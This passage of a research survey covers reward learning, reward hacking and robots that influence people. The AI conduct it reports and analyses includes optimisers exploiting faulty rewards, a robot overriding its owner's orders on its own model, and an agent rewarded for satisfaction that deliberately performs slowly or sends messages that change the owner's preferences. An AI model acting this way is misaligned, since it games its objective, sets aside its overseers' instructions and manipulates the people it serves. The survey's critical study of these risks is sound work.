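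E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies identically. It gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst possible regret, so that regret is low if and only if the distance is small. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

STARC needs samples of how the environment behaves, and its estimates can be poor in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of it, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly, with a random reward at 1.38 and the reversed reward at 1.71.

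Both measures also need a reference reward, but the intended reward is known only in tests. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and putting more trust in large groups of rewards that agree. This doesn't help if the methods make the same mistake, as they may well do when they learn from the same demonstrations.

### Why a reward can pass its tests and still train a bad policy

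The usual test of a learned model is to hold back some data and measure the model's errors on it. A learned reward can do well on this test and still make a robot behave badly. Suppose the reward is exactly right about every route through yard one except a shortcut through the vegetable patch, which the owner values at −20 and the learned reward values at 12. If one recorded walk in 1,000 takes the shortcut, the average error on held-back walks is 32/1,000 = 0.032. But a robot trained on this reward takes the shortcut every time. The owner values the best route at 2, so the robot's regret is 2 − (−20) = 22.

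The test measured the reward function's errors on walks people took, and training then changed which walks happen. This kind of distribution shift also makes a cloned policy drift from the demonstrated path, but here the optimiser also steers the agent toward routes that the reward function scores too highly.

Let ε be the average error on the recorded walks, and suppose that neither the best policy nor the trained one takes any route more than K times as often as it appears in the recordings. The return computed from the learned reward is then off by at most Kε for each policy. Since the trained policy scores at least as well as the best one under the learned reward, its regret is at most 2Kε. For the shortcut, K is 1,000, so the limit is 64. A low test error is therefore reassuring only if it is small compared with how often the recordings include the rarest route a policy might favor.

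Gleave and colleagues built a reward for a maze to demonstrate the problem. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Behaviour used for the comparison | EPIC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.017 |
| An expert's routes | 0.00005 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.397 |

The expert never goes near the spot, so the faulty reward looks almost perfect on the expert's routes. An agent trained on the faulty reward had a true return of about −30, compared with −5 for one trained on the true reward. The mixture revealed the fault because the expert's moves took the agent round the wall and the random moves then took it away from the goal.

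This can also happen with a reward that nobody has sabotaged. In the same maze, two versions of AIRL produced policies with true returns of −5.4 and −5.1 while they were learning their rewards. New agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards got −27 and −31. Apparently, the rewards were reasonable for the transitions the first policies made but wrong for others that the new agents tried.

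### Staying close to known behaviour

If a reward's errors are worst in unfamiliar situations, the agent can be penalised for entering them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. It calls a reward a correlated proxy if the reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy's.

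This definition is easier to satisfy than unhackability, which almost no proxy achieves. For example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes until a car does something human drivers hardly ever do, such as staying stopped on the ramp forever.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. Suppose r = 0.8. If a modest change has χ² = 0.25 and raises the proxy by 0.4, the true reward must rise by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If a drastic change has χ² = 9 and raises the proxy by 1.5, the lower bound is (1.5 − 1.8)/0.8 = −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen.

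Developers of language models already penalise departures from a base policy, usually with the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. One of two changes that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend is to use the χ² divergence instead, which penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy far more. Suppose the base policy is the owner's behaviour, and a robot always takes a route that the owner takes one time in ten. Treating each route as one action, the KL divergence is ln 10 = 2.3 and the χ² divergence is 10 − 1 = 9. For a route the owner takes one time in 1,000, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the χ² divergence is 999.

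The other change is to compare the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose can move far outside the healthy range.

The table shows true returns in five simulated tasks, with those for traffic and insulin in thousands. The insulin task reverses the true goal and the proxy from Pan's version, so health is the true goal and the proxy puts cost first.

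| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

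For the language model, each response counts as a single action, so comparing visits is the same as comparing actions. In every task, optimizing the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and adding the χ² penalty did better. But the researchers report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true return, which an engineer could not measure in practice. The formula for setting the strength in advance needs r, which also depends on the unknown true reward. Staying close to the base policy can also limit improvement. In the pandemic task, the χ² penalty achieved little of the improvement that was possible.

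Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule limits optimisation in a similar way, and it also requires the engineer to know roughly how wrong the proxy reward is.

### Repairing a written reward

A penalty leaves the faulty reward in place. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct it instead. Their method keeps the written reward and learns a correction g to add to it:

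repaired reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

Each round starts by training a policy on the current reward. A person then compares the policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, which can be a simple heuristic and needn't be good. The method then refits g to all the comparisons so far. Because each round uses trajectories from the newly trained policy, the person's effort goes to whatever the optimiser is currently exploiting.

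Suppose the owner left the flowers out of the written reward, so the returns in yard one are 6 for crossing the bed and 2 for taking the path. The robot crosses the bed, the reference policy takes the path, and the owner prefers the path. The method could fix the ranking by adding more than 4 to the path's return or by subtracting more than 4 from the crossing's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour subtraction, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high. They therefore penalise any correction to the preferred trajectory, and they also penalise corrections to pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. Both penalties shrink over the rounds, so the method can still fix a reward that was too low.

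On the benchmark tasks that Pan and colleagues designed, the method matched or beat methods that learn a reward from scratch, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons. Those comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward and made random mistakes of exactly the kind the method assumes. Real people's mistakes would not fit that assumption as well.

The repair is also reliable only in situations the comparisons cover. If all the comparisons come from yard one, the repair may subtract only 3 for each flower-bed square, which is too little to stop the robot from crossing the flowers in yard two.

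### Finding out what a trained model is optimising

With a language model, the fault may lie in a learned reward that only the developer can see. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to the trained model. This requires only the model's responses from before and after training.

Training on a reward usually includes a KL penalty. In theory, this training multiplies the probability of each response by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. We can therefore recover the reward from the change in probability, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. Suppose a model gave long answers to a question 20% of the time before training and 60% afterwards, while short answers fell from 80% to 40%. The logarithms of the ratios are ln 3 = 1.10 for long answers and ln 0.5 = −0.69 for short ones, so training apparently favoured long answers by the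 difference, 1.79.

Real responses are too varied to count like this. Beigi and colleagues instead train a reward model to pick out the trained model's response from a set of responses otherwise written by the earlier version. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another network's internal activity into many separate features, to break each score into a sum of contributions from those features. They flag features that contribute unusually much on known examples of reward hacking as possible signs of it. For a model with a bias towards length, the flagged features included ones for restating the same point and for adding needless caveats.

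In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real scores. A hacked response had a higher suspect score than an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the kind of hacking. The researchers then retrained the models with a penalty on the suspect features. In one test, this cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% without making the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

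The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of reward hacking, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like. As with all IRL, rewards other than the reconstructed one could explain the same change in behaviour.

### A written reward as evidence

The owner who wrote c = 3 tested that number in yard one and stopped when the robot took the path. A robot that knew this would not take the 3 literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this idea into a method. They treat a written reward as an observation about the intended one, and assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the designer's own test environment:

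P(written | true) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour in the test environment)

Here β describes how reliably the designer picks a good reward. The robot combines this model of the designer with a prior over true rewards, as in Bayesian IRL.

To keep the example small, suppose the owner could have written either c = 0, which sends the robot across the bed in yard one, or c = 3, which sends it along the path. If the true penalty is c, these routes are worth 6 − 2c and 2. The probability that the owner writes 3 is therefore

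exp(2β) / [ exp(2β) + exp(β(6 − 2c)) ]

The same formula applies to an owner who chooses between the two routes on a walk, so the robot learns exactly as much from the written 3 as from one demonstration in yard one. With β = 1 and true penalties of 1, 3, 5 and 8 equally likely at first, the probabilities become 4%, 29%, 33% and 33%. The robot learns little more than that c is probably above 2.

In yard two, a robot that takes the 3 literally crosses the bed and leaves the owner 2 worse off. A cautious robot compares the worst cases. The path is worth −2 whatever c is, while the bed could be worth as little as 6 − 16 = −10, so the robot takes the path. In yard three, the same caution leaves the owner 2 worse off, because the robot still avoids the bed even though the path is worth −6.

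Suppose the robot meets a surface the owner never thought of, such as wet cement. A new yard has the 8-step path of yard one and a 4-step route over two squares of cement. Let k be the true reward for driving over a square of cement. The test yard had no cement, so k made no difference to any behaviour there. It therefore drops out of the formula, and the robot's beliefs about k don't change. If k is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, the cement route is equally likely to be worth −14, 6 or 26, while the path is worth 2.

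A robot that takes the written reward literally sees no penalty for cement and drives across it. A robot that maximises the average return also drives across, because the average of the three values is 6. Only a robot that avoids bad worst cases takes the path, so the uncertainty is useful only if the robot accounts for it when planning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in grid worlds containing lava, which the simulated designer had never seen. Robots that optimized the reward as written often drove into the lava. Robots using inverse reward design largely avoided it when they could observe the terrain's features directly, but did much worse when they first had to classify the terrain, because they could mistake lava for the goal. The experiments used only simulated designers, who made only simple errors.

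Worst-case planning has two further weaknesses. It avoids good surprises as strongly as bad ones, so a robot facing cement worth +10 a square would give up 24 points of reward by avoiding it. Its choices also depend on where the engineer sets zero. If every reward is measured relative to one particular route, that route always scores 0 and looks safe. The researchers got the best results by comparing each plan with the behaviour the written reward had produced in the test environment. They expect the robot's uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer.

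### Teaching a robot that knows it is unsure

Inverse reward design assumes that the person gives no more input after writing the reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines a game in which the person can respond to the robot as it learns. The person and the robot share a reward, which is set by a parameter θ that only the person knows. Because the robot's goal is always the person's reward, it learns that the person wants coffee without coming to want coffee for itself.

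This changes how a person should demonstrate. In the paper's example, a person makes 2 items of stationery while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If they ignore the robot, they make 2 staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes only that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that they care about both and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

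Making two staples now and 90 later is worth 92(1 − θ) in total, while making one of each now and 50 of each later is worth 1 + 50 = 51. The mixed demonstration is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.55). An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The paper also tested teaching in a grid world with several rewarding areas. An expert demonstration goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. An instructive demonstration visits other good areas on the way. Over 500 random reward functions, robots that watched instructive demonstrations had lower regret than those that watched expert ones. They learned best when they expected the person to be moderately reliable, because random choices reveal nothing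 about the reward and perfect choices reveal less than moderately reliable ones.

The teacher in these tests was a program that knew how the robot would learn. A real person would have to guess how it learns, and the person and the robot might not settle on the same way of communicating. The paper shows that the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. That makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, though it is still hard for realistic tasks.

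### When should the robot obey?

A robot that is learning what its owner wants will sometimes receive an order that seems mistaken. Suppose the owner names a route in yard one before each delivery and mistakenly names the bed one time in ten, the same rate as on the walks. A robot that always obeys earns the owner an average of 1.4, the same as a robot that copied the walks. A robot that knows c is 5 can ignore the mistaken orders and earn 2.

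The picture changes if the robot's list of features leaves out flowers.

| Robot | What it does in yard one | Average return to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | path 9 times in 10 | 1.4 |
| Knows that c is 5 | always the path | 2 |
| No flower feature, step penalty fixed at 1 | always the bed | −4 |
| No flower feature, infers the value of a step | wanders for 16 steps | −6 |

The third robot sees only that the route through the bed is shorter, so it treats nine orders in ten as mistakes. The fourth tries harder to make sense of the orders and does worse. It can explain why the owner prefers the longer route only by concluding that the owner likes long routes, and more orders would make it more confident in that conclusion. It therefore takes the longest route available.

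The robot gains 0.6 by overriding orders when its model is right, but loses 5.4 or more when the model leaves out flowers. Including an irrelevant feature is usually less harmful than omitting a relevant one, because the robot can learn to give the extra feature a weight near zero but can't learn a weight for a feature it doesn't have.

The third robot could detect that something is wrong. With β at 0.366 and no penalty for flowers, its model predicts that the owner will name the path 19% of the time, but the owner names it 90% of the time. A robot that disagrees with its owner far more often than its model predicts should go back to obeying and report the mismatch.

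### The objection that it all rests on a human model

These corrections still depend on assumptions about people. Reward repair assumes that a person choosing between two trajectories follows the Boltzmann rule, and inverse reward design requires knowing where the designer tested the reward. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the owner tested the reward in the yard with wet cement and watched the robot drive across. If k were −10, the owner would have accepted a route worth −14 over the path, which was worth 2. With β = 1, the chance of that is about one in nine million, so the robot would be almost certain that cement is safe.

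A robot can be uncertain about the human model too, keeping several models and acting freely where they all lead to the same action. This worked for short and long paths in the yards, but it fails if all the models share the same mistake. Another option is to use methods that assume less. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses only a person's ranking of trajectories, so it needs no β, though the ranking still has to reflect what the person wants.

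Further questions can also expose a wrong model, as the owner's orders did for the robot without a flower feature. The robot still needs assumptions to interpret the answers, but they can be much weaker. When the path takes 14 steps, a robot that asks the owner which route to take only has to assume that the owner is right about that one choice, and doesn't need to estimate c or β.

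## Agents that lead by planning for the human's response

An agent that leads predicts how a person will respond to each action it could take, then picks the action with the most useful predicted response. In contrast, a robot that asks its owner which route to take uses the answer to learn what the owner wants.

### The driver in the next lane

Suppose a self-driving car has to merge, and a driver in the next lane is slightly behind it. The car can wait for the driver to pass or edge in now.

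| Car | Driver | Return to the car | Return to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| waits | holds speed | 2 | 5 |
| waits | brakes | 2 | 3 |
| edges in | holds speed | −20 | −10 |
| edges in | brakes | 6 | 2 |

A car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle assumes they will hold their speed whatever it does. Under that assumption, waiting is worth 2 to the car and edging in is worth −20, so it waits. A car that plans for the driver's response predicts that they will brake if it edges in, because braking is worth 2 to them and holding speed is worth −10. Edging in is then worth 6 to the car, and waiting is still worth 2, so it edges in. The two cars differ only in whether their prediction of the driver depends on their own action.

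Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, wrote this as one optimisation inside another. Let x be the starting situation, u_R the car's steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and u_H the driver's. The predicted response is

u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

and the car chooses

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

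R_R is the car's reward and R_H is the driver's. Sadigh and colleagues learned R_H by inverse reinforcement learning from people driving in a simulator, so the method can be used for agents that lead as well as agents that follow. A follower adopts the inferred reward as its goal, whereas this car pursues R_R and uses R_H only to predict the driver.

Planning for the driver's response doesn't determine whose return the car maximises. A car that maximised the driver's return would make the same prediction but wait, because the driver gets 5 if it waits and 2 if it edges in. A car that maximised the sum of the two returns would edge in, because the sum is 8 if it edges in and 7 if it waits. Adding the returns requires a common scale, which demonstrations alone don't provide.

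Modeled fully, the merge is a game in which the autonomous car and the human driver each plan around the other's plans. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) doesn't solve this game, because the computation is prohibitive and because people don't work out game-theoretic equilibria in everyday tasks. It instead assumes that the driver foresees the car's plan for the next few moments and responds as well as possible, without trying to influence the car. The car carries out the first step of its plan and then plans again.

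To improve a plan, the car has to know how the driver's response shifts when the plan does. At the driver's best response, the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero, and it must stay zero as u_R changes. Differentiating that condition gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

Suppose a measures how far the car has edged over the line, b is the driver's speed in metres per second, and the driver's reward is R_H = −½(b − 30)² − ab. Then ∂²R_H/∂b² and ∂²R_H/∂a∂b are both −1, so the formula gives −1, and each extra unit of edging slows the driver by 1 metre per second. Solving directly for the driver's best speed gives 30 − a, which falls at the same rate.

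### Merging, blocking and backing up

Sadigh gave the car a basic reward for avoiding collisions and keeping up its speed, then added a term for a chosen effect on the driver. When the term penalized the driver's speed, the car merged in front of them to make them brake. When it rewarded the driver's sideways position, the car straddled two lanes, which pushed the driver into a third. At an intersection, the car backed up slightly to get the driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these maneuvers. The same planner produced all of them, including ones that look courteous, like backing up, and ones that don't, like cutting in.

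Ten licensed drivers then took the human's role, using a steering wheel and pedals in a simple simulator. They slowed down, changed lanes and went first significantly more when the car planned to make them do so, though their behavior didn't match the model's predictions exactly. The experiment tested whether the car could influence drivers as planned, but not whether they were better off. It involved one driver at a time and used the same estimated reward for everyone.

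### Acting to learn about the person

Edging in is safe only if the driver notices. Let p be the chance that the driver is distracted and will hold their speed. Edging in is then worth 6(1 − p) − 20p, which beats waiting only if p is below 4/26, or about 15%.

If the car puts the probability p that the driver is distracted at 30%, it should wait, but it could first nudge towards the line. Suppose attentive drivers brake at a nudge 90% of the time and distracted drivers 20%. If this driver brakes, the probability that they are distracted falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.63), or about 9%, and the car can edge in. Without the nudge, both kinds of driver would have held their speed, and the car could not have told which kind this one was.

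Sadigh rewarded the car for learning about the driver by adding to its reward λ times the reduction in its uncertainty about them. The car nudged into the driver's lane, braked in front of them, or crept forward at an intersection to see how they would respond. Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car identified whether they were paying attention more accurately by probing than by watching, and it backed off from distracted drivers. The reward also included a penalty for collisions, but λ, which Sadigh set by experiment, determines how much inconvenience and risk the car will impose to learn about the driver.

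A household robot can probe more gently. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* describes a robot that helps a person cook without knowing which of 30 recipes they have in mind. The robot looks for critical decision points, situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. It finds them by adding up how much the predicted next actions differ for every pair of goals. For example, if the person could be making a parfait or oatmeal, the robot fetches a spoon, which is useful for both. The person must then fetch either sugar for the parfait or salt for the oatmeal, which reveals the recipe.

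In simulation, the recipes took 18.7 steps on average. The robot's mistakes added 0.7 steps, compared with 7.0 for a version of Sadigh's probing method and 11.0 for a robot that didn't steer people towards informative choices. The simulated cooks always followed a recipe on the robot's list, so the simulation didn't test the robot on other dishes. The method also assumes that cooks won't change their minds halfway through, which a real cook might do.

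The researchers used the same method in a game of hide-and-seek, where the person does not want the robot to know their plan. The seeker robot showed itself briefly to drive the hider towards a revealing spot, then moved out of sight to see which way the hider went. In trials with physical robots, where a researcher steered the hider, the seeker caught it in 27 time steps on average. Searching at random took 39 steps longer, and simply chasing the hider took 24 steps longer.

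### Meeting the same person again

The driver in Sadigh's model responds to a merging car in the same way every time, but real drivers learn. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that slows down to calm the traffic behind it. The first time, the driver behind slows down too. If that driver saw no reason to slow, they overtake the next time, so slowing down no longer calms the traffic.

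The robot does not model the other agent's reward. It summarises the other agent's behaviour as a strategy z, a short list of numbers that stays fixed during an encounter and can change before the next one. One neural network takes the record of an encounter and predicts z for the next. Another uses z to predict what the robot will observe and how much reward it will get. Training the two together makes z capture whatever about the other agent affects the robot's observations and reward. The robot gets no separate reward for influencing the other agent. It maximises its total discounted reward over many encounters, so it will accept less reward now if that leads the other agent to a strategy that gets the robot more reward later.

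Xie and colleagues tested this on air hockey. A robot learned to block shots from a second robot, the striker, which always aimed away from the last block. The blocker stopped 91% of the final 100 shots, compared with 44% for a standard learning algorithm without strategies. The blocker also earned a bonus for stopping shots on the left. It drew 41% of the shots there, compared with a third for a version that predicted strategies but planned for only one shot at a time. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so at most half of its shots could have gone left.

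The influencing version failed against people because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which didn't work when a person's shots were imperfect. Xie and colleagues therefore tested the version without influence against an expert human player, and it stopped 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 for the standard algorithm. This is good evidence that a robot can predict how a person's strategy will change, but not that it can influence that change.

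People also differ in how they adapt. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) describe a robot that earns reward for building the same tower of blocks as its human partner. If the robot keeps choosing green, a cooperative partner will switch to green, a competitive one will switch to orange, and a third will ignore the robot's choice. A robot that has learned only one rule for how partners react will fail with most of them. Their robot learns to recognise the partner's rule as well as their current strategy, and to expect the rule to change. In two studies with people, a game of tag and the tower task, it earned more reward than earlier methods. Parekh and Losey also derive a lower bound on how well it should do on average with new partners, which holds only if those partners come from the same population as its earlier ones.

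Robots can also use existing recordings to learn how to influence people. This approach, offline reinforcement learning, avoids trying out half-trained tactics on people, but the recordings have to include the human responses that the robot will later rely on.

### Influence and trust

Drivers learn not to let in a car that always gives way. Earlier methods for long-term influence, including one by Sagheb and colleagues, addressed this by making the robot unpredictable so that people stayed cautious. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) measured how that unpredictability affects trust.

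Their controller estimates φ, the driver's belief that the car will yield, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let H be the entropy of that belief, which is 0 when the driver is certain and 1 when φ = 0.5. The controller weighs two costs:

influence cost = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²

trust cost = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

| Driver's belief that the car will yield | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
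| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Of these three beliefs, the one that leaves the driver unable to tell what the car will do has the lowest influence cost, and the one in which the driver confidently expects the car to yield has the lowest trust cost. A yielding controller minimises only the trust cost, and a pure-influence controller minimises only the influence cost. An adaptive controller switches between the two costs from one encounter to the next. It switches to the influence cost when fewer than 60% of its last five merges have succeeded or when φ rises above 0.7. All three controllers reject plans with too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge.

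Thirty people drove against each controller 20 times in a simulator and rated it on a seven-point scale. The table gives the medians.

| Rating | Yielding | Adaptive | Pure influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Discomfort | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People increasingly took advantage of the yielding car as the encounters went on. The adaptive car made them give way about as well as the pure-influence car did, and they trusted it significantly more than the pure-influence car. Mun and colleagues describe this as preserving trust, but the adaptive car's median trust rating of 3 is below the midpoint of the scale and two points below the yielding car's. People also found the adaptive car harder to anticipate than the yielding car, with medians of 4 and 6 respectively.

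A car might influence drivers without losing as much trust if it were predictably assertive, so that drivers knew it would merge. Mun and colleagues tested such a car in simulation, and the simulated drivers gave way to it no more than they did to the yielding car. The researchers conclude that unpredictability produces the influence. However, they had programmed the simulated drivers to turn cautious when unsure about the car and aggressive when sure of it, so the result largely follows from that assumption. The 30 participants never met a predictably assertive car, though their response to one would be more useful to know. The researchers also ran the adaptive controller on a real vehicle, which merged successfully in front of a human driver over repeated encounters.

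### Leading a group

Predicting each person's response becomes impractical in a group, so Li, Kwon and Sadigh model who follows whom (*Influencing Leading and Following in Human-Robot Teams*). Their leader-follower graph has an arrow from each person to the teammate or goal they seem to be following, weighted by how likely that is. The researchers learned the weights from simulated games and from 186 recorded games in which pairs of people moved towards a leader or goal they had been told to follow.

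Suppose three rescuers are heading for the island on the left, and a drone has learned that the survivors are on the right. If Ana is following Ben and Ben is following Carla, the drone needs to redirect only Carla. In simulated games, Li and colleagues used the graph of who follows whom to lead a team to a better goal, but also to distract a team and to reverse the roles of leader and follower.

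On a whole road network, the leader may be a planner that controls many cars. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes self-driving cars that take longer routes to relieve congestion, and ride prices that encourage passengers to accept those routes. In traffic simulations, the average delay in the best outcome with altruistic cars was a quarter of that in the worst outcome with selfish routing. Comparing a best case with a worst case exaggerates the benefit, but human drivers do benefit from being influenced, because the planner's objective is to reduce everybody's travel time.

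### The case for leading

Leading can make a robot more useful. Human drivers often plan for how others will respond to them. A car that instead treats drivers as moving obstacles may wait a long time to merge. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) found in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that planning for the driver's response was more efficient.

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Coadaptive Value Alignment* that robots change people's trust, expectations and comfort whether or not anyone intends it. An agent that treats the person as fixed can still raise its reward by changing them, and its designers will have no variable for tracking or limiting that change. They propose adding the person's state of mind to the decision process, along with a prediction of how each action will affect it. The agent then balances progress on the task against the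 person's satisfaction. For example, it might work more slowly for a while to win back someone's trust. Designers could cap how fast the agent may change a person's trust, or penalise it for reducing their autonomy.

To support the claim that robots affect people's state of mind, Tsoi and colleagues asked students to steer a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently while others watched. The observers' ratings of the robot's competence correlated with the instructions at 0.69. Few people would have doubted that robots have this effect, and the safeguards are still only proposals.

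The argument is a convincing reason to model influence, but a robot can model its influence without exploiting it. An engineer could have the robot predict how its actions will change the owner and use the prediction only to avoid large changes. Rewarding the robot for the owner's satisfaction goes further, because satisfaction is a proxy that the robot can raise by influencing the owner. Tsoi and colleagues note that people judge results against their expectations and prefer performance that improves to performance that declines, even when the total is the same. A delivery robot with this reward could therefore score well by being slow on purpose in its first week.

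### The case against leading

In the merging example, edging in raises the car's return from 2 to 6 and lowers the driver's from 5 to 2. The plan worked, but the car's reward has no term for the driver's loss. Adding the driver's return to the car's reward would fix this only if the reward inferred for the driver were accurate and on the right scale.

A robot's influence can also fade as people adapt to its behavior, as did the overtaking driver in Xie's example and the drivers who exploited Mun's yielding car. When the robot responds by becoming less predictable, people trust it less, and it may then have trouble getting their cooperation on other tasks.

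Tsoi and colleagues raise another problem, which they call influential inseparability. An agent that can influence someone for good can use the same ability to harm them. The cooking robot and the hide-and-seek robot use the same ability for different objectives, as do the drone that redirects a rescue team and the robot that distracts one. Testing whether a robot can influence people therefore does little to show whether it should be allowed to. The objective needs a separate review, ideally one that includes the people the robot would influence.

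### Followers and leaders compared

| | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs to know about the person | What they want, as distinct from their mistakes | What they will do in response to each of its actions, mistakes included |
| Whose reward it maximises | The person's, as well as it can estimate it | Whichever one its designer chose |
| What happens when its human model is wrong | It does the wrong thing for the person | The person doesn't respond as planned |
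| What can go wrong when its model is right | Little, if it plans well | It may get its way at the person's expense |

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a reward and its opposite can explain the same behaviour. An agent that follows the human has to know which one is right, but an agent that leads only needs to predict what the human will do, and both rewards give the same predictions.

An agent that leads has to predict how people will respond to actions that no one may have taken before. Sadigh's driver model came from people driving among cars that followed fixed routes and never reacted to them. Using the model to predict how drivers respond to a car that nudges and backs up applies the inferred reward in a new setting, which raises the same problems as it does for agents that follow.

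Followers and leaders also fail differently. When a follower goes wrong, its owner gets something they didn't want and can correct it. A leader that predicts badly may crash or miss its merge, which is easy to notice. But a leader that succeeds at another driver's expense looks fine on its own measures, and the driver it cut off can't correct it, so engineers have to measure the effect on the human separately. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) proposes doing this for merging cars by recording how safe the other driver feels, how they rate the car's behaviour, how hard they have to work and whether the merge succeeds. It uses merges between two human drivers as the baseline, which is sensible because human drivers also make each other brake.

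## How an agent built to follow can end up steering people

The merging cars influenced drivers because their designer had them plan for it. An agent can also influence people when its designers only meant it to satisfy them. If its reward depends on what a person says, chooses or wants, and its actions can change those things, it can earn reward by changing the person. An optimiser may find this strategy even if no one thought of it beforehand.

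### A message in yard one

Suppose the delivery robot in yard one can spend one step sending the owner a message that lowers c, how much the owner minds each flower-bed square the robot crosses, from 5 to 0. The robot then crosses the bed, so it takes 5 steps in all.

| Plan | Return by the owner's original wants | Return by the owner's wants at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 2 | 2 |
| Bed | −4 | −4 |
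| Message, then bed | 10 − 5 − (2 × 5) = −5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

The robot should send the message if the owner's wants at delivery count, and take the path if the original wants count. Better reward inference can't settle which wants count, because the robot in the example already knows c exactly, both before and after the message. The owner who gets the message is also sincerely pleased with the result.

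The numbers in the table also don't show whether the message is objectionable, because they would be the same whether it was true or a lie. Most owners would be glad to learn that frost has killed the flowers, but not to be falsely told that the flowers are plastic.

### Decision processes with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates things. Each θ has its own reward function, and the transition rule now gives the probability of the next θ as well as the next state:

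T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In the yard, θ is the owner's c, and sending the message is an action that changes c. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. Yard one is normatively ambiguous because the path is best when c is 5 and the bed is best when c is 0.

People also change on their own, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequence of θs that the person would go through under that policy. A policy influences the reward if it leads to a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the reward. If the robot does nothing, c stays at 5. To maximise the owner's satisfaction at delivery, the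 robot has to send the message, so this objective creates an incentive for influence. The definition covers both helpful and harmful influence.

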